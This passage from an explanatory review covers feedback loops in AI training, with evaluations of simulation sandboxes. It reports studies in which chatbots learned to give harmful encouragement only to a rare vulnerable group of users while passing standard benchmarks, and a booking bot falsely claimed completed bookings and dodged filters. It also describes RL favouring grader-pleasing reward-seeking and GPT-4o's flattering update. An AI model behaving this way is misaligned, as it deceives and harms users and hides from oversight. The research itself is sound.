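In this first test, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers, which is hard to believe for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two types, whose background text suggested either a gullible person who depended on the chatbot or an independent person. The independent users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were the vulnerable type, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. This also happened when the text did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

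A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 80% of independent users and 30% of vulnerable users give good advice a thumbs up, while 10% of independent users and 90% of vulnerable users give one to harmful encouragement.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Share of all conversations with a thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
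| Harmful encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 80.2% |

A chatbot does best by giving good advice unless it can tell the users apart, in which case it gains by treating them differently. The vulnerable group's size hardly affects that incentive, but it does affect how long the chatbot takes to learn to treat them differently. The company would see satisfaction rise by about one point, and if it read 100 random conversations, it would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. A sandbox with several types of synthetic user therefore has to report the bias metric for each type and include enough users of the rare types to measure it.

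Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot's scores were no different from those before training. Mixing ordinary safety data into each training round, up to 75% of the total, improved the scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, so the benchmarks overstated how well the remedy worked.

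Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have completed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

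GPT-4o-mini also produced many of the harm scores. If it misses a subtle form of manipulation when filtering, it may also miss it when scoring, so the filtered chatbots could be more harmful than they appear. Some measures, such as whether the user went ahead with the risky choice, came directly from the simulation and are less prone to this problem.

No real people took part. The simulated users gave the model its incentive to do harm, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up for risky choices was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. That is plausible, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT model for being too flattering. But the experiment gives little evidence of how many users would reward serious harm or how clearly their messages would identify them. It also had no restarted arm, so it can't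 show whether restarting would have helped as it did with DPO.

### Why some traits spread during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats a similar cycle many times within one training run. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. A trait can spread because it earns reward or because it tends to appear alongside something else that does.

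Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to quantify these pressures using a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to please the grader whatever the task.

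Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced at every step. If the run is split equally across 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced at only 100 steps, while reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, can be reinforced at all 10,000. The habit could start out much rarer than any of the tricks and still become more common than them. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy mathematical model, that enough variety in training makes up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. A sandbox that trains on one narrow task may therefore miss traits that would spread in a more varied loop.

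Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Using synthetic documents, they taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another party, such as its users, wanted something else. The later versions sided with the grader more often, but this result comes from a single training run.

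*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in their training and in other ways, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking. Sandbox designers should therefore not assume that increase.

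### When the judge has a bias

In many preference loops, a language model judges which answer is better, so any bias it has influences training in every round.

Answer length was an early test case. In 2024, Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with repeated rounds of DPO. In each round the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became a training pair. GPT-4 rated the answers as increasingly helpful, but they also grew steadily longer, and became much longer than those from a model given ordinary preference training without repeated rounds. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A stronger instruction to be brief made the answers considerably less helpful.

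They interpret the growth in length as amplification of an existing bias. But the judge may have scored long answers higher, and DPO itself can favour length. Its loss adds up log-probability ratios over all the tokens in an answer, so small changes can add up to a large total in a long answer. If each token contributes 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens contributes 1 and an answer of 300 tokens contributes 3. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reduces this effect by sampling tokens in the calculation, and reports improvements of 5% to 12% over ordinary DPO.

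A control arm in which a coin toss picks the winner of each pair would help to separate these explanations. If answers still grow longer on average over many lineages, the cause lies in the model or the training method. If they grow longer only with the real judge, its choices are the cause, and researchers can then check whether it rewards length directly or something that usually comes with length, such as detail.

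A judge may also rate its own writing too highly. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked six language models to translate, write text and solve mathematics problems, then criticise and revise their own work. Each model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher. The study measured self-bias as the model's score minus an outside measure of quality. For translations from Yoruba into English, a human rater assessed 50 outputs from before revision and 50 from after ten rounds, on a 25-point scale. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations became more fluent but no more accurate.

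Xu and colleagues imitated the selection step of a self-rewarding loop, in which a model generates several answers and selects the one it scores highest for the next training set. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the self-bias of the answers Llama-2-7B selected rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points. Two other models showed smaller increases. They did not retrain any model on the selected answers, so the experiment measures the bias in the answers such a loop would train on, not how training on them would change the model.

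Some of that increase would occur even if the judge did not favour its own answers. Suppose 32 answers are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The answer with the highest score will be overrated by about 10 points on average, because the top score usually goes to an answer with a large positive error. Scores are inflated in the same way when a model keeps only the revisions it scores more highly. To separate self-preference from this effect, researchers can have the judge also select among another model's answers and compare how much it overrates the winners in each case.

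Some evidence pointed to a real preference for familiar style. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations from a separate translation system, but their bias rose after they had paraphrased those translations. The paraphrases were usually worse, but the models' scores did not reflect this. Feedback from a separate evaluator reduced the bias and improved the translations, although that evaluator could see the correct translation, which a judge in a real loop rarely could. The largest Llama 2 model also had less self-bias than the smaller ones. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges, but the tests are still useful.

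Ren and colleagues also found a similar advantage for outside checks. In their puzzle, models passed examples from one generation to the next, without retraining, and had to recover a hidden rule. With Claude 3 Haiku, 30% of lineages ended on the intended rule when nothing checked the examples, 15% when the model checked its own rule, and 50% when a program did the checking. For two versions of GPT-3.5, self-checking helped, but the program helped more.

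Researchers can measure a judge's bias before using the judge in a loop, where even weak preferences build up. They write pairs of answers that differ only in the trait being tested, such as the same advice with and without a compliment, and show each pair in both orders in case the judge favours the first answer. A judge with no preference should choose the complimentary version half the time. Detecting a true rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 200 independent pairs, and detecting 55% takes about 800.

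The result still needs to be compared with human choices. If people also choose the complimentary answer 60% of the time, the judge represents them accurately, and the loop will amplify a bias they have. If people choose it half the time, the sandbox would predict a drift that their ratings would not cause. The comparison should use the kind of people who will rate the product, because paid annotators and ordinary users may reward different things.

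A separate arm of the experiment can replace the judge with one from another model family. If the two arms drift in different directions, differences between the judges are affecting the result. Agreement is less conclusive, because different language models may share the same bias. The judge that supplies the ratings should also not be the only one that measures the outcome. As the model learns to produce outputs that its judge rates highly, its scores from that judge will rise, even if people would say the outputs were getting worse.

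## What loops with real people and deployed systems show

Researchers have very rarely observed a full feedback loop in a deployed system, from a model's outputs through retraining to a change in the next model's bias. Most real-world evidence covers only one or two of these steps. Companies seldom publish what a model trained on, and they usually change several things between versions, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of the feedback. The partial evidence is still useful for testing sandbox assumptions, such as the assumption that people's judgements stay the same while the model changes.

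### People who learn from a biased model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested that assumption in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65.3% of new groups as "more sad".

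That overshoot is amplification within one training step, which a further test helps explain. Glickman and Sharot retrained the classifier on correct labels after switching just enough of them to make 53% "more sad", and its bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random but still 53% "more sad", the classifier answered "more sad" every time. As with the image tagger, the skew grew most when the images contained no information about the label.

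Next, 50 new people judged faces, saw the classifier's answer after each judgment and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot measured people's first answer for each face, before they saw the classifier's. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to an average of 56.3%, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

In a human-only chain, 50 people took the classifier's place. After studying the original participants' answers, they answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the original group. When another 50 people saw this second group's answers, their own rate of "more sad" answers hardly changed (from 50.6% to 51.5%, p = 0.48). Two other groups of 50 received false information about whose answers they were seeing. The table gives the average rise in "more sad" answers over baseline, in percentage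 points.

| Source of the answers | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The classifier's answers were much more biased than the people's, so participants who saw them had more bias to learn. This makes the comparison a poor test of whether people learn more readily from machines. The false labels are a more direct test. They did have an effect, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker and concerns how the bias grew over time.

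Effects in other tasks were smaller. In one, 120 people estimated the share of dots moving to the right while interacting with an algorithm that overstated it by 25 percentage points. Their estimates rose by about 2 points, or by 5 in a longer follow-up with 50 people. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so interacting with a model can also make people more accurate.

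The most realistic experiment used pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two groups had 100 participants in total.

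Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the responses of people the first had biased, so they did not observe a second round of the loop. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. Without a classifier, the bias tended to fade with practice. The original participants answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block and 51.9% after that.

The results still suggest a correction to the ceiling δ/h, which assumes that fresh human data have no excess bias. Suppose people's labels move a fraction c of the way towards the model's. The human part of the training set then has an excess of ce, and the steady excess becomes

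e = δ / [h(1 − c)].

With a calibration error of 2 points and 20% human data, the ceiling is 10 points if the model's output doesn't affect people. The c of about 0.2 in the longer dots experiment would raise the ceiling to 12.5 points, and the c of about 0.75 in the last block of the faces experiment would raise it to 40. People who rarely see the model's output would probably move much less than participants who saw it after every answer. But a sandbox that replays old human labels sets c to zero, so it may underestimate the drift.

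### The Los Angeles police trial

In simulations of predictive policing, patrols increasingly concentrated on the same places. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for racial bias in a field trial of the algorithm that Lum and Isaac had simulated. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. Each map came at random from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The comparison covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

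The ethnic shares of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on algorithm days (8.5%) than on analyst days (14.9%).

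This is useful evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not greatly change whom the police arrested. It doesn't settle whether a runaway loop exists, partly because the analysts in the comparison arm also use crime records, and in the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, ordinary crime maps produced feedback loops too. If both methods lead police to the same neighbourhoods, the ethnic shares of arrests will match even if both are biased.

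The two arms also shared the same streets. A crime recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's next map, and vice versa, so a loop that gradually distorted the records would affect both arms. Randomising by day can't detect this cumulative effect. To detect it, researchers would need to assign whole areas to one method for a long time.

The trial was also short, lasting 167 to 239 days per division. Even the longest run involved fewer than 5,000 box assignments, so a slow drift like the one in the earlier urn example would hardly show.

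Brantingham and colleagues measured the ethnic shares of arrests over the whole trial, but a loop would show up as a trend during it, such as target boxes falling more and more often on the same few blocks. Their data also leave out stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and they acknowledge that their comparison can't show whether arrests in both arms were already biased.

The trial's algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which mostly come from the public rather than from patrols. Simulations of runaway feedback would not have predicted much feedback from such data, so the trial doesn't contradict simulations based on drug arrests or crimes that officers discover. Brantingham and colleagues also say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

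Patrols may even have weakened the loop by preventing crime. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. There is also reason for caution about the deterrent effect. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* points out that several researchers on the 2015 study behind these figures had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

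### The flattering ChatGPT update

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the closest case to a full loop. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Ratings of earlier outputs thus entered the training of the next version, which behaved differently. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. The company also said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

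It's hard to know how much of the change in flattery came from the ratings. The same update also altered the use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of flattery before and after the update. Training the same update without the new ratings signal would have tested the signal's effect much better.

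The case also covers only one round of the loop, so it can't show whether flattery would have kept growing, as some traits did under continued preference training in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, and scoring each version for flattery might have revealed a trend.

In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard benchmarks missed harmful behaviour that users rewarded, and OpenAI's tests missed the GPT-4o problem in much the same way. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the update. In the simulations, however, the chatbot could learn to behave badly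 only with a vulnerable minority of users. The GPT-4o problem was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to act within days, but one that affected only a few users might have lasted much longer.

There is also some evidence that real people favour flattering answers, as those simulations assumed. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it. The same answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. This supports the direction of the assumed effect, but simulating ratings would still require an estimate of how often people give such answers a thumbs up.

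### Beliefs that return through a chatbot

A chatbot might also influence what people believe and then learn those beliefs back from them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

In their mathematical model, each person keeps collecting noisy evidence about some quantity. A chatbot pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence, even though it already contains their own belief. The same evidence therefore counts again in every round. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the chatbot's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the chatbot. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. If

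(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, it is enough for both trust values to exceed 0.1.

This threshold, which seems worryingly low, depends on the chatbot adding up its users' confidence. If the chatbot averages their beliefs instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. People would then have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual may shrink as the group grows.

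They also used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions. Each person held an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and repeatedly consulted the authority. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one 200-round run about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

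No model is retrained in this simulation, the simulated people receive no new evidence, and their instructions set how much they trust the authority. GPT-4.1-Nano also plays every part, so the group may just be converging on an opinion the model tends to produce anyway, as iterated learning would predict. Researchers could check this by using an authority that can't see the group's opinions. If the average still reached 0.9, feedback from the group would not be the cause.

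Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree of topics and measured how widely the messages ranged across the tree. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues also looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of the models, and on their main measure the trend in diversity turned downwards each time. A stricter analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and other differences. Estimated diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant,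 and the main one was not (p = 0.07). All six measures describe the same users, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Even if diversity reliably fell after each update, that would not establish a feedback loop. The new version must also have learned from users' earlier messages and then influenced later ones, and researchers can't confirm the first step from the logs. People might also ask about different things because the new version is better at certain tasks. Less varied questions don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs, since someone can stop discussing politics with a chatbot without changing their views. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped and describe the evidence as preliminary. They suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's answers for some users.

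The logs do count against taking the simulation literally. It predicted near-total agreement, while the real users showed modest changes that differed between models.

### How much of the web AI writes

When generated text returns to training through the web, the rate of drift depends heavily on how much of the new data people wrote. Several teams have estimated this with AI detectors:

- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive.
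- Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, sampled English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers use.
- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for detector errors.
- He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted English websites whose text is mostly machine-written.

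| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
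| He and Govindan | Mostly machine-written websites | January to July 2026 | 21% |

Some of these differences arise because a crawl contains many old pages, which makes AI's share of all text much lower than its share of new text. However, the Pew Research Center cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random sample.

The estimates of 10% and 33% for English pages in the same archive, one month apart, are harder to reconcile. Both teams used the Open Pangram detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, adjusted for missed and wrongly flagged pages, and left out pages with little text. It isn't clear how much each of these choices contributes to the difference. The real uncertainty is therefore much larger than their interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for all languages.

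Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. This fits simulations in which generated text loses variety. They found no significant link between the monthly AI share and factual errors or uniformity of style, but with only 33 months of data, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

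None of these percentages measures how much of a training set is AI-written. Developers often combine crawls from many years. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection built from 96 crawls, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its multilingual successor also used 96, dating from 2013 to April 2024. If a developer combined 90 crawls containing no AI text with 10 crawls of the same size that were 24% AI-written, 2.4% of the combined text would be AI-written.

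Filtering then removes most of the raw crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that three public filters kept only 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2% of one crawl, partly because much of it was not in English. The AI share after filtering depends on whether generated pages survive more often than human ones. A starting share of 24% would rise to 39% if generated pages were twice as likely as human ones to survive, and fall to 14% if they were half as likely.

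Filters designed to select good writing don't necessarily favour human writing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that learned quality filters scored some generated text above genuine text. One widely used filter learned to recognise good text partly from synthetic chatbot answers, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). He and Govindan counted only pages that had passed a filter designed for training data, and still found that about a fifth of the remaining sites were mostly machine-written.

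*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) finds that some parts of the web restrict AI crawlers more than others. If sites with professional writers block crawlers more often than sites full of generated text, generated text will make up a larger share of what crawlers can still collect.

If models wrote 35% of the new text in every training set, the human share h would be 65%. With a calibration error of 2 points, the simple formula would give a steady excess of about 3 points, whereas in a loop without human data the excess would grow without limit. Sandboxes that train only on model-made text are therefore much harsher than the web was in 2026. The difference is shrinking, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages has grown by about 8 points a year since January 2025. The formula also treats all generated text as the output of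 one model, while the web contains text from many. Their errors could partly cancel or, if the models share biases, add up much as one model's would. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the damage seen in single-model loops would occur in such a mixture.

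## How to validate a sandbox and which predictions it can support

A sandbox can mislead because its program contains a mistake, or because the program works as intended but differs from the real system. Engineers call the check for mistakes verification and the check for resemblance validation. In Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation, verification would check that the program adds 20% to recorded crime wherever it sends police, while validation would check whether real patrols find 20% more crime.

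Verification needs no real-world data, because researchers can run the program on cases whose answer they already know:

- Put the faithful tagger in place of the real model. With 300 tags per generation, the average nurse share over 100 lineages should still be within about 1.7 points of 66.7% after ten generations, and the spread between lineages should be close to 8.5 points.
- Swap the two groups' labels throughout the starting data. Every signed gap should change sign and keep about the same size, unless the designers deliberately gave the groups different rules.
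- Set the share of model-made data to zero. The main arm should then match the human-only arm, apart from chance.

A program can pass all of these checks and still simulate users who behave nothing like real ones.

### Tests that need no real data

The easiest test is to inject a known bias and see whether the sandbox recovers it. A single control arm with a known push can show that the sandbox detects an effect. In a fuller version, one researcher chooses several pushes, such as −5, −2, 0, 2 and 5 points per generation, and another estimates them without knowing which is which. If the estimates are −3, −1.2, 0, 1.2 and 3, the sandbox gets every direction right but understates the size by 40%, which the researchers can correct for. The test checks only the measuring procedure and provides no evidence that the real loop contains such a push.

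A harder test is to vary every assumption the researchers chose rather than measured, and report which conclusions still hold. FairSense automates this test. She et al. argue that the simulated environment can be useful without being perfectly accurate, because it only has to identify the factors worth measuring or monitoring.

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, each with its own rules for how users respond. In all six, a recommender's accuracy on an existing dataset predicted how highly the simulated users would rate its recommendations. Recommenders that showed a wider range of items earned higher ratings in one environment, but there was no such relationship in another, so that finding depended on the rules.

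If bias grows in 700 of 768 combinations of assumptions, that 91% depends on which values someone chose to enter, so it isn't the probability that bias will grow in the real system. The 68 exceptions are often more informative. If all of them have a high share of fresh human data, the conclusion becomes "bias grows unless people supply most of the data", which a company can check against its own records.

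Some assumptions are easy to overlook, such as the choice of language model that plays the users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on retail customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark and found that success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Rebuilding the loop with another model or simulator can expose this kind of dependence.

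A rebuild is most convincing when a second team works from a written description of the real loop rather than from the first team's code. Pagan and colleagues complain that published simulations rest on ad hoc models, which makes their assumptions hard to compare. Without that comparison, we can't easily tell whether two simulators agree only because they share an assumption.

### Tests against real data

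A company that has kept records of several past versions of its model can fit its sandbox to the early ones and use it to predict the later ones. It has to split the records by date, since a random split would give the sandbox information about the period it is supposed to predict.

Holding back later data matters because very different loops can look alike at first. Suppose the first three versions of a model have gaps of about 10, 12 and 13.6 points. Three rules fit these figures:

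| Rule | Second version | Third version | Sixth version | Eleventh version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes a fifth of its distance to a ceiling of 20 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| The gap grows by 1.8 points each time | 11.8 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| The gap grows by about 17% each time | 11.7 | 13.6 | 21.6 | 46.5 |

A measurement error of half a point would hide the differences between the predictions in the early data, but by the sixth version they are far enough apart to test. The sandbox should also have to beat two simple forecasts, one that the gap will stay the same and one that it will follow a straight line. If it can't, modeling the loop in detail has not improved the prediction.

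Researchers who test a sandbox on past data often know the outcome already, and they may adjust the sandbox until it reproduces that outcome. They can avoid this by forecasting the bias of the next real model before its release. The forecast should name the bias metric, the test data and a range of values. It should also state how the company is expected to train the model, including how much model-generated data it will use and how it will filter that data. If the company does something else, the researchers can rerun the sandbox with the actual figures. If the original forecast was wrong but the rerun matches the real result, this suggests that the sandbox had the right mechanism and that the error came from its inputs.

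One correct forecast of direction is weak evidence because a coin toss would be right half the time. Five correct forecasts in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which would have been enough to test five forecasts.

In the strongest test of a sandbox, a company randomly assigns some of its live users to a model that retrains on data its own outputs have influenced, and others to a model that retrains without those data. It then compares the difference between the two models with the sandbox's prediction. Each model must learn only from its own users, or the two feedback loops will mix, as they could in the Los Angeles police trial.

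A live test with one model per arm compares only two lineages, however many users it has. A million users per arm would measure both models very precisely, but one may have drifted by chance. Splitting each arm's users among ten separately retrained models would show how much lineages vary. This costs more, and the test must also run long enough for several retrainings. A live test may also be unethical, since a company that suspects its loop harms people shouldn't expose a random group of them to it for years. Live tests are therefore easier to justify for film recommendations than for medical warnings.

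### Why matching one generation is not enough

Most live comparisons cover fixed versions of a system, so they check one step of the loop. Suppose a sandbox matches one real retraining fairly well and estimates that each generation multiplies the bias by 0.95, give or take 0.10. This seems reassuring because the bias appears to shrink. But over ten generations, the possible results are

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

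A 10-point gap could fall to 2 points or rise to 16, so even the direction is unknown.

The margin of error would have to be smaller than 0.05 to establish the direction here, and about 0.02 to predict the size of the bias after ten generations to within about 20%. It shrinks with the square root of the number of lineages, so reducing it from 0.10 to 0.02 takes 25 times as many. Extra lineages only reduce the error due to chance. If the simulated users behave unlike real ones, the estimate will still settle on the wrong value.

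Observing more generations is often a better use of the same effort. If the bias after ten generations is 0.60 times its starting value, give or take 20%, the average multiplier per generation must be between about 0.93 and 0.97. But this doesn't help with a system that has been retrained only once.

Errors matter less in a loop with plenty of fresh human data, because each batch moves the model back toward the human data and the effect of old errors fades. If each generation adds 2 points of bias, give or take 1, and people supply 20% of the data, the excess bias settles between 5 and 15 points, which is a wide range but clearly an increase.

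The effect of one generation can also change as the loop runs. Testing only the first step would have been misleading for two recommenders in Krauth and colleagues' simulations. In one environment, a recommender called AutoRec barely beat random recommendations at the first step, but quickly matched the best systems once it had data from its own recommendations. Another recommender, which showed everyone the highest-rated items, did no better than random when users' tastes were fixed. It did much better when repeated exposure could change their tastes, because it made users like the topics it recommended.

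*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates simulated shoppers in two separate ways, using 64,729 recorded sessions from a large Asian shopping platform. In replay, the simulator is given the real situation at every step and predicts the shopper's next action, so an early mistake can't affect later steps. In rollout, the simulator's own actions determine the situation it is given next, until the session ends.

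In a replay test of retraining, researchers would give the sandbox the real training data for each generation and compare only its next model with the real one. In a rollout test, they would give it only the starting data and let it generate everything after that. A sandbox that passes the replay test but fails the rollout test may still be useful for forecasting the next release.

Averages can also mislead. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies a loop in which an AI agent writes to its own store of information. It reports that in one setting only 3.6% of 220 runs ended between the two extremes, so the average described almost none of them. Because a company has only one real lineage, a useful forecast for a loop like this would give the probability of each extreme.

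### How simulators compare with real users

Krauth and colleagues' result about accuracy does not show that simple tests predict live performance, because their "online" performance was simulated. They also collected the starting data by sampling users and items at random. This was a sensible way to isolate later effects, but it removed the bias that a deployed recommender would have left in its records.

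*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022), a position paper, argues that many of the usual measures computed on existing data correlate poorly with live results, and that simulation is a better alternative. But a simulator itself needs to be compared with live results before it can replace those measures.

Some studies that simulate live tests do not check their results against real ones. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes A/B Agent, in which language models play users and compare recommenders for films and fashion. More sophisticated recommenders beat simpler ones, which the researchers describe as consistent with real-world trends. This is encouraging evidence about the ranking, but a simulator can rank very unequal systems correctly without predicting the size of any difference. Zhao and colleagues list A/B Agent among the systems that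 nobody has validated against a live test on a production platform.

In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues at Google (2024) simulated new users of YouTube Music, who choose artists they like when they first join. The researchers trained the simulated users on data from people who had joined earlier, using those people's later listening to estimate their true tastes. A user model fitted to one selection algorithm can fail when the algorithm changes, so they used data from several algorithms. They also connected the simulated users to the production software.

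Hsu and colleagues report that the simulator reliably predicted how new algorithms would perform on key measures after release. This is probably the most favourable evidence for simulators in this group of studies, though the researchers were assessing their own company's tool. The task was also short, since each person joins only once. The researchers acknowledge a small feedback loop in their data, because the artists people chose at the start affected what the service recommended and so what they later listened to. They expect this influence to weaken over longer periods as people search and explore for themselves.

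Zhao and colleagues also ran two recommendation policies in simulation and compared the difference between them with the result of a live controlled test of the same two policies on the shopping platform. Of the simulators they evaluated, their own came closest to the real difference. But they tested only one pair of policies, so it's unclear whether their simulator would do so again, and they built the benchmark themselves.

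Direct comparisons between simulated and real users are still scarce in interactive settings, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). One of the larger ones is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-Bench tasks. The simulators behaved more uniformly and cooperatively than the people did. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously.

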